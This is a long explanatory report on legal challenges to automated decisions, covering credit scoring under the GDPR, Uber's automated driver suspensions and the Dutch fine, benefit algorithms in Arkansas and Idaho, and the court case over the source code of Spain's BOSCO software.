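One objection is that a single outcome cannot prove a probability wrong. A woman with an 80 per cent chance of paying her bills may still fail to pay, and if she does pay, that does not show that the figure should have been 95 per cent. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a borrower with a high salary and little debt who defaults after losing her job or having an accident. Her default would not show that the lender was wrong to think her a good risk.

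The probabilities can be tested on a group. If an agency gives 1,000 people an 80 per cent chance of paying, about 200 should fail to pay. If the probabilities are right and the cases are independent, the number will usually fall between about 175 and 225. If only 120 fail to pay, the agency has been too pessimistic about the group. Under Wachter and Mittelstadt's requirement of statistical reliability, the agency would need evidence of this kind.

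Such tests are least informative about the people most likely to complain. The operator cannot know whether CK would have paid for the contract it refused her, because it only sees whether the customers it accepts pay. If most companies turn away people with low scores, the agency has few results to test those scores against. It could look at how the same people pay their rent or electricity. Companies could also accept a small random sample of them, but would lose money if the scores were right.

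Another objection is that a score is an opinion rather than a fact. Colorado's legislature took this view when it exempted opinions, predictions and scores from its right of correction. Forcing an agency to publish a higher score than it believes is right would make the score less useful to lenders and might interfere with freedom of expression, which Wachter and Mittelstadt accept as a limit on their proposal. But they ask only that the inference be reasonable. An honest opinion can still rest on irrelevant data or a method that does not work, and it is fair to ask a company that sells opinions for use in important decisions to justify them.

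Companies also need some secrecy. Competitors could copy a method an agency had spent years developing, and applicants who knew every weight might change details that affected their score but not their ability to pay. Wachter and Mittelstadt recognise that the right would have to be balanced against trade secrets, intellectual property and the freedom to conduct a business. The procedure in *Dun & Bradstreet* suggests one way to balance them. An agency could give its full statistical evidence to a regulator and a shorter justification to the public. This would protect the formula, but people would have to trust the regulator to examine the evidence properly.

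### An invented score

Suppose Lena applies for a phone contract. The operator automatically rejects anyone whose score from a credit agency is below 60 out of 100, and it rejects her. The agency starts everyone at 40 points and adds 25 for a clean payment record, up to 15 for time at the current address and up to 20 for how reliably people in the neighbourhood pay their bills. Lena gets 0, 10 and 5 points for these, so her score is 55.

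She should write to both companies. She can ask the operator which score it received, what threshold it used and whether anybody considered her application. She can ask the agency for the personal data it used, the score it sent to the operator and an explanation of how it reached that score. Companies normally have a month to answer such requests under the GDPR. If the refusal was an automated decision that relied on the contract or consent exception, she can also demand that a person review it.

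A useful answer from the agency would tell her that she received no points for her payment record because of an unpaid €70 bill, 10 points for having lived at her address for four years, and 5 for her neighbourhood. It would also tell her that she would have scored 80 without the bill. Replying that it had considered her payment record, address and neighbourhood equally would not satisfy the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, nor would sending her a page of algebra. The agency might be able to keep the exact points for other neighbourhoods secret, but it should not hide that her neighbourhood counted.

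Lena can now compare the answer with her own documents, with her file and with the refusal.

| What Lena finds | What it suggests | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The file lists the €70 bill as unpaid, but she has a receipt | A false record | Correcting the record, which raises her score to 80 |
| The file lists no unpaid bill, but she received no points for her payment record | A calculation error or data from another person's file | A recalculation, which should also give 80 |
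| The agency tells her she scored 80, but the operator refused her for a low score | The operator received a different score or misread it | A review, though she does not yet know which score is right |
| The bill really is unpaid, but five more points for her neighbourhood would have got her the contract | A possibly unreasonable inference | A demand for evidence that the neighbourhood predicts payment |

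Lena's receipt probably meets both the standard for triggering a review and the standard for overturning the refusal, because the agency's own rule gives her a passing score once it corrects the file. A mismatch between two scores, as in CK's case, should meet the first standard but may not meet the second.

The last case contains no contradiction, because the agency followed its rule and Lena's neighbours may well pay late. She could argue that her neighbourhood is irrelevant once the agency knows how she pays her own bills. To test this, someone would have to compare people with similar payment records in different neighbourhoods, using data that only the agency holds. If they paid equally reliably, the 20 points for neighbourhood would be hard to justify. At present Lena has no clear right to make the agency run that test.

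### Later rulings and changes to the law

Less than two weeks after the ruling in CK's case, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers to point out the right to information about credit scoring. An Austrian court later rejected a credit agency's claim that it made no automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the court ordered the agency to explain the procedures and principles it had actually applied.

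The *SCHUFA* ruling has also led to a ban on scoring one complainant. In September 2025 the Austrian authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on the person's score for use in automated decisions unless the complainant consented, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The ban gives the complainant more than a correction would, but a company that cannot obtain a score may refuse the contract or ask for a deposit.

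It is less clear how the rules apply when a shop calculates the risk itself. Westphal (2025) reported in *Scope of GDPR curbs on automated credit scoring* that a dispute between an Austrian consumer group and an online retailer had brought this question before the Court of Justice. The outcome could affect whether online shops are allowed to decide automatically which customers may pay after delivery.

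In March 2026 the Court ruled on abusive requests for personal data in *Brillen Rottler*, a German case listed in Digital Policy Alert's *Court of Justice of European Union issued judgment* (2026). The case also concerned compensation for GDPR breaches. A rule against abusive requests should pose little risk to someone who asks for her data to check a credit score, since the Court had held in CK's case that the main purpose of the right to an explanation is to let people contest decisions.

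Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, creates another right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are among these systems, except those used to detect financial fraud. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

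Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 can apply even if an employee made the final decision. But it does not include a right to contest the decision, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. The organisation that uses the system must give the explanation, so a phone operator might have to explain a score that another company calculated, and would need that company's help to do it well. A simple points formula like the one in Lena's case might not count as an AI system.

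Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In June the EU adopted amendments to the AI Act that postpone many of the rules on high-risk systems (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026). The agreement behind the amendments set new dates for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*, 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so it arguably kept its original date. A company could reply that the right in Article 86 depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in the chapter with the postponed rules.

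In November 2025 the European Commission made a separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus on data and privacy law, to rewrite Article 22 of the GDPR as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present, an applicant can argue that automation was not necessary for a €10 phone contract because an employee could have checked the application. The change would remove that argument but keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision.

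The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were less keen on the change. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a German lobbying letter from April, complained that the Council's second draft was practically the same as the existing Article 22. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they also want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. That would avoid a new dispute about whether it covers scores and other inferences.

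Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, noted that the European Parliament had not adopted a position by 25 October. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text and it takes effect, people can still rely on the existing Article 22 and the Court's interpretation of it.

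## Uber drivers cut off on suspicion of fraud or low ratings

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software blocked European drivers from the app they used to get work because it had detected signs of fraud or passengers had rated them poorly. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the company €824,990,000 for letting software make these decisions without human involvement. Uber has appealed.

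A suspicion of fraud is about a driver's past conduct, whereas CK's credit score in Austria was a prediction about bills she had not yet received. Trip records can therefore help to confirm or refute the suspicion. Uber holds most of those records and nearly all the evidence of whether an employee looked at them before the driver lost access.

### From a fraud signal to a closed account

Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it closed their accounts for alleged fraud, and Uber described its process to the courts. Its software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. The Leiden law professor Zwenne (2023) quotes the courts on the next steps in *Profilering en geautomatiseerde besluitvorming, andere rechten van betrokkenen, en transparantie*. Depending on how serious or prolonged the activity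 seemed, Uber warned the driver or had its risk team investigate. The software also automatically blocked the driver's access until he contacted the company. Two members of the risk team had to agree that there was a consistent pattern of fraud before Uber closed an account permanently. If they disagreed, a third employee investigated.

One sign of fraud was an unnecessary detour that raised the fare. Another, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, was accepting trips without intending to complete them. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) mentions one driver Uber accused of irregular trips and another it accused of installing software to manipulate the app.

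Uber could block drivers in the Netherlands without suspecting fraud if they cancelled more than 20 per cent of the trips they had accepted, according to Seghrouchni (2021) in *Het arbeidsrechtelijk lot van de Uberchauffeur*. It could also exclude drivers whose average rating was too low. The Dutch data protection authority (AP) found that low ratings led to an automatic temporary block, and persistently low ratings to a permanent one.

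Uber sent three of the four drivers in the Amsterdam case messages that accused them of fraud but gave no details. It told the fourth what he had supposedly done. It told all four that the decision was final.

### Innocent explanations for a suspicious trip

Suppose a driver called Samir takes a passenger 9 km when Uber's suggested route is 6 km. Location data can show that he drove the extra 3 km, but not that he did it to overcharge her. Seghrouchni notes that the final fare depended on the route actually driven, which the driver chose in consultation with the passenger. Samir could therefore have taken the longer route to earn more, but the passenger may also have asked for it.

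The table shows some other explanations and the evidence that could help to choose between them.

| Pattern | Conclusion against the driver | Other explanations | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A longer route than Uber suggested | He wanted a higher fare | A road closure, the passenger's request, a GPS error | Other drivers' routes at that hour, messages with the passenger, the raw location data |
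| A cancelled trip | He never meant to complete it | An absent passenger, a breakdown, a wrong pick-up address | The car's movements before he cancelled, his waiting time, calls and messages, a repair bill |
| A low average rating | He drives badly or treats passengers badly | Too few ratings, anger about the price or the traffic | The number of ratings, the individual scores, passengers' comments |

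A trip log may be ambiguous on its own. If two drivers each cancel ten minutes after accepting a trip, the log can contain the same entry for both. Location data might show that one drove to the pick-up point and waited while the other stayed parked 3 km away. The second driver looks more suspicious, but he may have had a flat tyre.

Uber's staff were supposed to look for a consistent pattern, which is sensible because one odd trip proves little. Repetition is strong evidence, though, only if the innocent explanations would not repeat as well. Suppose an honest driver has a 5 per cent chance of taking an unusually long route on any trip. If the trips are independent, only about one honest driver in 16,000 would take five or more long routes in ten trips. But if the city closes a bridge near where he usually works, he might take a long route on most of his trips for a month. Comparing him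 with other drivers in the area would reveal this, and only Uber can make that comparison.

Ratings have a similar weakness. Suppose the cut-off is an average of 4.7 stars out of 5. A new driver with 18 five-star ratings and two one-star ratings averages 4.6 and loses his account. An established driver with two one-star ratings and 198 five-star ratings averages 4.96 and keeps his. Every rating may be recorded correctly, but two angry passengers are weak evidence that the new driver is worse than the established one.

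Drivers can collect some evidence themselves, such as dashcam footage, their phone's location history and garage invoices, but the data Uber gives them may be incomplete. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* reported that in 2021 an Amsterdam court let Uber blur the start and end points of trips. That presumably protects passengers, but it makes an alleged detour harder to check.

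### The Dutch regulator's decision

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, complained to the French data protection authority (CNIL) on behalf of 171 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its main European establishment in the Netherlands, according to CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026).

The AP found two breaches of the GDPR, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber violated Article 22 by making fully automated decisions with significant effects on drivers. The AP's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said of the drivers, "From one moment to the next they no longer had any income." Uber also violated Article 13, which requires companies to tell people about such decisions when collecting their data.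 The AP said Uber had since stopped both violations.

The decision is dated 17 August 2026, and the AP confirmed it four days later. The fine is the second largest under the GDPR. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, calculates that it equals about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, against a maximum of 4 per cent. Under Dutch law, Uber does not have to pay while its challenge is pending. The same French complaint had already led to fines of €10 million for failing to inform drivers and €290 million for transferring their data to the United States.

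The AP had not published its full decision when Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations* analysed the case, so outsiders could not assess the evidence behind it. It is unclear from the published summaries whether any driver had committed fraud. The AP objected that no person had examined the cases before Uber cut the drivers off, which would be a breach even if a driver had committed fraud. An innocent driver could use the decision to argue that Uber had treated him unlawfully, but he would still need evidence about his trips to clear his name.

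The AP was stricter about temporary blocks than the Amsterdam District Court. In March 2021 the court accepted that Uber had blocked drivers automatically after a fraud signal, but held that the effect was too brief to be significant. The AP considered it significant because a blocked driver cannot earn money through Uber. Uber maintains that such suspensions were usually short, but a driver who depends on the app may lose a day's wages before he reaches an employee, and more if the employee does not accept his explanation. The length of the suspensions therefore matters to the appeal, and Uber should be able to prove it from its own records.

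### Uber's reply and the figure of 126 drivers

Uber called the fine disproportionate and said that its policies include human review and a chance to dispute suspensions. Both Sterling and Stanciuc (2026), in *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*, reported that Uber denied ever automating permanent deactivations. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, reported instead that Uber "no longer" deactivated accounts permanently by automated means alone, which would imply that it once had.

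Uber also argued that the decisions had affected few people because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low customer ratings in 2021. *Uber fined €10 million for infringement of privacy regulations*, the AP's notice of an earlier fine, gives a figure of about 120,000 Uber drivers in Europe at the time of those infringements. On that basis, Uber deactivated roughly one driver in 950 for low ratings that year. If the figure is right, Uber rarely excluded drivers permanently for this reason, which is relevant to the size of the fine.

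The figure leaves out all drivers Uber suspended or excluded on suspicion of fraud, and it covers only one of the five years. It probably also leaves out temporary blocks for low ratings, which may have been far more common. The 171 French complainants cannot be used to count the missing drivers, because their complaint also concerned data transfers and a lack of information, and some of them may never have lost access. Rijo notes that the AP has not published its own count.

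The low total of 126 closed accounts does not show how Uber made the decisions. Software could have closed all of them, or employees could have reviewed every one. Uber would have to produce its review records for those drivers to settle this. Someone would also have to examine the ratings behind the exclusions to find out how many were mistaken.

### What the Amsterdam appeal court made of human review

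The courts examined Uber's claims about human review in a case brought by four drivers, three from the UK and one from Portugal. The drivers contested their deactivations and asked for meaningful information about the logic behind them (EU Law Analysis, 2021). They argued that software had made the decisions and that Uber had never heard their side.

Uber replied that two members of its risk team in Kraków, Poland, had reviewed each case under internal protocols that required them to consider facts beyond the software's signal. In March 2021 the district court accepted this account and held that the deactivations were not automated decisions. In a separate case that year, the court issued a default judgment ordering Uber to reinstate a group of drivers, because Uber had not contested the claim.

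On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reversed the district court's finding on three of the four drivers. The court was not satisfied that the staff's involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted in TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Uber had described a procedure but had not shown how the employees influenced these particular decisions or what qualifications or knowledge they had, and there was no sign that anyone had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures of the risk team speaking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to exclude him permanently.

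The remaining driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, and he did not dispute this, so the court found it plausible that a person had really been involved. The court did not have to decide whether he had committed fraud or whether the interviewer had judged him fairly.

Uber said it was disappointed that the court had not recognised its "meaningful human review". It pointed out that the ruling concerned a few drivers deactivated between 2018 and 2020 in very specific circumstances. That is a fair point, but Uber's evidence about its general procedure had also failed to persuade the court.

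### What Uber had to disclose

The court ordered Uber to give the three drivers the personal data on which it had based the deactivations, in a form that let them check whether the data were accurate and lawfully used. Uber also had to disclose, at an aggregate level, the factors in the decision and their relative weight, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the ruling (Metikoš, 2023). The court rejected Uber's argument that trade secrets justified withholding everything.

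A driver like Samir would need both kinds of information. He might learn from the weights that long routes counted heavily against him, but he would need the trip data to find out which routes Uber meant and to remember why he took them.

In October 2023 the district court found that Uber had not fully complied, because it had given two of the drivers more information about the human review but none about the automated part of the decision. By then Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, growing by €4,000 a day, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* by their union, ADCU. In May 2025 the Dutch contact point for the OECD's guidelines on responsible business found that Uber's deactivation practices were not transparent enough and did not give drivers adequate ways to complain.

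The appeal court ruled that people have a right to an explanation of a decision's logic only if the decision is fully automated, so the driver whom Uber had interviewed did not get one. Metikoš criticises this limit because software can be crucial even when a person makes the final decision. An employee might interview Samir, for example, but rely on a fraud score that neither of them understands.

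### What counts as human review, and who must prove it

The appeal ruling and European guidelines together indicate that a company needs to show that an employee examined the individual case, knew enough to recognise an innocent explanation and was free to reject the software's conclusion. The court did not require an interview in every case, but often only the driver knows why he took a particular route. The review should also take place before the driver loses access if the loss is significant, and the AP considers temporary blocks significant.

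A protocol proves only what employees were supposed to do. The best proof would be a record, made at the time, of who reviewed the case, what evidence they considered, what the driver said and why they rejected his explanation.

Figures for the whole team can help too. If staff reject 300 of every 1,000 fraud signals, they are not approving everything. If they reject only two, the software may be very accurate, or the staff may be following it without question. The same uncertainty arises when clinicians sign off on software recommendations. Uber could investigate by having other employees review a sample of cases without knowing what the software or the first reviewers concluded.

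The appeal court started from the ordinary Dutch rule that whoever makes a claim has to prove it, so the drivers had to assert, and if necessary prove, that the decisions were fully automated. But because Uber held most of the relevant information, the court required it to give unusually detailed reasons for denying the claim. Uber failed to do so for three of the drivers, who therefore won without access to the risk team's records.

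Three weeks earlier, the Amsterdam District Court had gone further in a case against Facebook. Zwenne quotes its ruling that the GDPR requires the company to prove that its use of personal data is lawful. If Uber gave a detailed account of its review and the evidence for and against that account were evenly balanced, the driver would lose under the appeal court's rule, but Uber would lose if the court applied the Facebook ruling to human review.

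## Benefit software that misapplied the rules in Arkansas and Spain

In 2016 the US state of Arkansas began using software to set disabled people's hours of home care, and about 4,000 people lost hours. An error in how the software handled cerebral palsy produced wrong results for hundreds of people. In Spain, a program called BOSCO refused an electricity discount to people who appeared to meet the legal conditions.

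Uber's drivers had to argue about how to interpret their trips, but these programs applied written rules. Anyone with the rule and the facts could in principle work out the right answer and compare it with the software's. But officials in Arkansas could not explain their rule, and the Spanish government refused to release its code.

### How Arkansas turned a questionnaire into hours of care

Medicaid is the American public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, run jointly by the states and the federal government. Arkansas's ARChoices programme, part of Medicaid, pays for carers who help people wash, eat and get out of bed so that they can stay out of nursing homes. It had room for 8,176 people in 2017, according to *ARChoices*, a guide for beneficiaries from Legal Aid of Arkansas.

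Until 2013, a nurse visited each applicant, asked about 30 questions and decided how many hours of care to allow. Arkansas then introduced a questionnaire of more than 280 questions, but the nurse still decided the hours. From 2016 the nurse only recorded the answers, and software set the hours using a method called Resource Utilization Groups. InterRAI, an international non-profit network of health researchers, had designed the method.

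For everyday tasks such as eating or using the toilet, the nurse generally gave a score from 0 (independent) to 6 (totally dependent). Other questions covered diagnoses, symptoms and treatments. Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, reported that only about 60 of the items affected the result. The software worked through the answers like a flowchart and placed each person in one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of weekly hours. InterRAI's method defined the groups, but Arkansas chose the hours, and the state's Department of Human Services admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind that choice.

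In an invented example with much simpler rules, the nurse assesses Ruth, who has cerebral palsy. The nurse gives her 4 points for moving in bed, 3 for getting on and off the toilet, 3 for using it and 2 for eating, for a total of 12. People who score at least 12 get 40 hours a week if they have cerebral palsy or another listed condition, and 30 hours if they do not. Everyone who scores lower gets 20 hours.

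| | Correct result | Code that ignores her diagnosis | Nurse enters 3 for moving in bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Cerebral palsy in the assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cerebral palsy counted by the software | Yes | No | Yes |
| Weekly hours | 40 | 30 | 20 |

Ruth could find the nurse's mistake by reading her assessment, and challenge it with a statement from her doctor. She could not find the coding error that way, because the assessment would correctly list her cerebral palsy.

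Lecher reported that in the real system, some people lost dozens of hours of care a month because they scored a 3 instead of a 4 on one of a handful of items. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, had been getting 56 hours a week. After her 2016 assessment the software gave her 32, although her condition had not improved.

The department reviewed the results in May 2016 and found that 47 per cent of beneficiaries had lost hours. Officials said that a substantial share had gained hours, and that the old system had left room for favouritism and arbitrary decisions by nurses. Brant Fries, the president of InterRAI, argued that the method let states divide limited resources according to research on people's needs. Software treats identical answers identically, which nurses may not, but it also repeats a coding error in every case that the faulty code handles.

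Fries criticised how Arkansas had introduced his method. He said he advises states to adjust people's care gradually and to give staff some discretion to change the results, and that Arkansas had done neither.

### How the coding errors came out in court

Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid of Arkansas, first heard about the change from Bradley Ledgerwood, a city councillor with cerebral palsy whose mother is his paid carer. In 2016 Legal Aid sued the department in federal court on behalf of Ledgerwood and Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman. The lawyers did not yet know that an algorithm set the hours. Nurses had told people only that the computer was responsible.

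The lawsuit forced the department to hand over the algorithm's logic, 16 pages by Legal Aid's count, and to let the lawyers question officials under oath. The head of the division in charge of ARChoices and his senior staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

At the trial, De Liban asked Fries whether he could work out the right group himself from a person's assessment. Fries did so with Jacobs's answers. After a break, a lawyer for the state told the court that the software had used the wrong calculation and that the state would restore her hours.

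The lawyers traced the problem to the Center for Information Management, the company that had put the method into software for Arkansas. It had mistakenly used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and gave most of them too few hours. The company's president, Douglas Zimmer, accepted that the cerebral palsy error was the company's own, but said the company had believed it was using the right version for diabetes.

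Fries did not regard the omission of diabetes as an error. New York used the same version, and he called the choice between the two versions marginal. Yet he reported to the state that the omission had disadvantaged about 19 per cent of beneficiaries, roughly 1,500 people, and that the other version suited Arkansas slightly better. If Arkansas had knowingly chosen the version without diabetes, people could have objected only to the policy, not to the code. The omission is harder to defend as policy if it was a contractor's mistake.

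De Liban also found faults that might have come from the questionnaire or the method. One assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems, which was true only because the foot was missing. De Liban also said that catching pneumonia could move a person to a different group and reduce their hours, which Fries denied. A what-if query could have settled this by running one person's answers twice, changing only the answer about pneumonia.

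### Why ordinary appeals did not find them

At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed against a decision and nine had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who won on procedural grounds. The hearings did not check the software, and the people appealing had no way to show that the code was wrong, so the low success rate does not show that the decisions were accurate.

Legal Aid advised them to bring medical records, doctors' statements and a log of the extra help relatives were giving. This evidence could prove that a nurse had understated someone's needs or that the new hours were too few. For Ruth, it would confirm that she has cerebral palsy, which nobody at the hearing would dispute.

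An appeal also carried a financial risk. People who appealed within ten days kept their old hours until the hearing, but those who lost owed the department for the care they had received in the meantime.

In internal emails about the cerebral palsy error, some officials suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to object. De Liban replied that beneficiaries could hardly have appealed over a fault the department itself had not noticed. One official later wrote that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

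### The grounds on which the Arkansas judges ruled

The federal judge, D. P. Marshall Jr., decided the case on 1 November 2016 without ruling that the coding errors made the cuts unlawful. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas' *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), Jacobs won on her claims about notice (what the department had told her about the reduction) but lost on her claim that the programme had no standards people could ascertain. The department responded by adding lists of the answers that had changed since the previous year and resumed using the algorithm.

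Even this limited victory took a great deal of work. In July 2017, after Jacobs had died, the court ordered the department to pay $83,787.30 for 378.9 hours of legal work and the cost of questioning witnesses (*Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie*, U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas, 2017).

In January 2017, seven beneficiaries had meanwhile sued in a state court over how the department had adopted the rule. They alleged that the algorithm had reduced their hours by 43 per cent on average, according to Justia's summary of a ruling in their case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*. The state court temporarily barred the department from cutting their hours. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order and ruled that the beneficiaries did not have to go through the department's own appeals before suing.

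On 14 May 2018 Judge Wendell Griffen ruled for the beneficiaries. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*, state law requires an agency to give the public notice of a proposed rule, and the department's notice had not described the nature and significance of the new method. Griffen barred the department from using the algorithm until it properly adopted the rule.

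This ground was much easier to prove than a coding error because the beneficiaries needed only the published notice and the statute. The coding errors had come out through months of litigation and the testimony of the method's designer. But the department could correct a defective notice without changing the software. Legislators approved an emergency rule in the same week, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Griffen held the department in contempt for continuing to use the formula, but the state's Supreme Court overturned that finding five to two. By 2019 the department had adopted a new rule and Griffen's court had lifted the ban. With nothing left to decide, the Supreme Court dismissed the department's appeal.

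Arkansas then moved to a different system. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by De Liban's later organisation, TechTonic Justice, describes the new system as technically simpler but says it rated 30 per cent of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. For many, the cuts took effect before they could appeal. Other states still use tools from the InterRAI family, and Dow (2026), a disabled blogger, cites a September 2026 NBC News investigation into cuts for almost 900 disabled people in Nebraska.

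### The Idaho formula and its missing data

In Idaho, a court did rule on the formula itself. The state's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for the services they need to live at home or in the community. An assessor visits each person and records their needs, and a spreadsheet calculates the budget.

The calculation starts from a fixed amount, then adds or subtracts a sum for each answer. In *K.W. ex rel. D.W. v. Armstrong*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho gives the example of one plaintiff whose budget started at $24,476.75. The software subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, bringing the budget to $30,167.94 before the remaining adjustments.

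Around 2011 many people's budgets in Idaho fell sharply, in some cases by 42 per cent. When they asked why, the state refused to disclose the formula because it was a "trade secret", an argument that also kept teachers in Houston from checking their scores. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in January 2012. Its legal director, Richard Eppink, told Stanley that the judge ordered the state to release the formula within a couple of weeks (Stanley, 2017, *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case*).

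The ACLU then hired experts to examine the formula and the records behind it. Idaho had begun with 3,512 records from 2009 and 2010 and discarded about 1,300 because they were plainly wrong. Another 643 had Medicaid numbers that matched nothing in the state's systems. Others were incomplete or unbelievable, including one with a budget of $24 million. The state loaded 998 records into its statistical software, which could use only 733 of them.

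The judge, B. Lynn Winmill, put the unused share at 66 per cent of the original sample. That figure fits the roughly 2,200 records left after the first cull, but the unused share of all 3,512 records is 79 per cent.

Idaho answered that 733 records were still enough for statistically significant results. A sample of that size can give a good estimate of an average if the missing records resemble the rest. But the state's analyst had found that one region was substantially underrepresented, which he blamed on a change in how it kept its database. Suppose care costs $40,000 a year in a region with a quarter of all participants, and $30,000 elsewhere. The true average is $32,500. If half of the expensive region's records are missing, the average in the data falls to about $31,400, and collecting more records with the same gap would not correct it.

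The formula's results were also evidence against it. State employees estimated that it gave 10 to 15 per cent of participants too little. Staff had increased 62 per cent of the budgets they reviewed at people's request, though people with adequate budgets were presumably less likely to ask. Idaho had since abolished this review. The state pointed out that the average participant did not use the whole budget, but Winmill replied that hundreds of budgets could be inadequate even if the average was satisfactory.

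In March 2016 Winmill held that the formula was unreliable enough to deprive people of benefits arbitrarily, violating their constitutional right to due process. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2016), he told the state to work with the ACLU on improving the formula and testing it regularly. Idaho had never checked how many people the formula left with too little in benefits.

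Winmill also dealt with errors in the inputs. Assessors copied scores by hand from a long questionnaire booklet onto three worksheets, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Idaho would not let people use the booklet at appeal hearings, because its publisher held the copyright and feared that people would learn how to answer. Winmill found that this made errors impossible to prove. He ordered the state to let people see the relevant parts of the booklet and present them at a hearing, and suggested a court order to stop wider copying.

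A dispute over disclosure later delayed the replacement. After the parties settled, Idaho chose a different assessment, but its publisher would not release the manual. The court ruled for the participants, the publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. Judge Winmill of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho held the state in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline, though he acknowledged that it had made serious efforts (*Memorandum Decision & Order*, 2025). According to the ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong*, last updated in November 2025, Idaho had still not introduced a fair system. In the meantime, the settlement lets people return to their earlier budgets if those were higher.

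### What BOSCO decides and why Civio wanted its code

Spain's *bono social* is a discount on electricity bills for consumers classed as "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable". People apply to their electricity company, which checks whether they qualify using BOSCO, software that belongs to the ministry responsible for energy and compares their circumstances with official records. People can qualify through low income, and separate conditions apply to large families and some pensioners.

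Civio, a Spanish non-profit that campaigns for open government, built an online tool to help people check whether they were entitled to the discount. It then heard from people who met the published conditions but had been refused. These refusals suggested a fault but did not show its source. The tax records could have been out of date, the company could have entered the wrong details, or BOSCO could have applied the wrong rule.

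In 2018 Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical documents and its source code, the instructions programmers write to make a program. Spain's transparency council told the ministry to release the specification, which describes what the program should do, and the test results, but not the code. Civio compared this material with the law and concluded that BOSCO wrongly turned down some widowed pensioners and some large families. The errors may have affected thousands of people.

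For example, a large family might qualify whatever its income, but a program that looks up income first and stops when it finds no figure would refuse the family before reaching the rule about large families. The specification might reveal the wrong order, but if it has the right order and the programmer changed it by mistake, only the code would show the error.

### The Spanish Supreme Court's ruling

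The government argued that the code was its intellectual property and that publishing it would help attackers find weaknesses in a system connected to personal data. Two lower courts accepted its refusal to release the code. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) recounts that the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case in November 2024. The court ruled on 11 September 2025 that the ministry had to provide the code.

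Spain's transparency law lets public bodies withhold information to protect interests such as security and intellectual property, but a refusal must be proportionate. In *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025), the Supreme Court (Tribunal Supremo) treated access to public information as a constitutional right that individuals can enforce against the administration. It then weighed that right against the government's two objections.

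The court did not accept that owning the copyright was enough to keep the code secret, since the state used BOSCO to decide who received a public benefit. It recognised that disclosure can expose security weaknesses, but reasoned that independent scrutiny can also find them and lead the administration to write safer code. This reasoning is plausible for a program that applies eligibility rules, because its security should depend on passwords and access controls, not on keeping the rules secret. A public body could still have good reason to withhold a password or server address left in the code.

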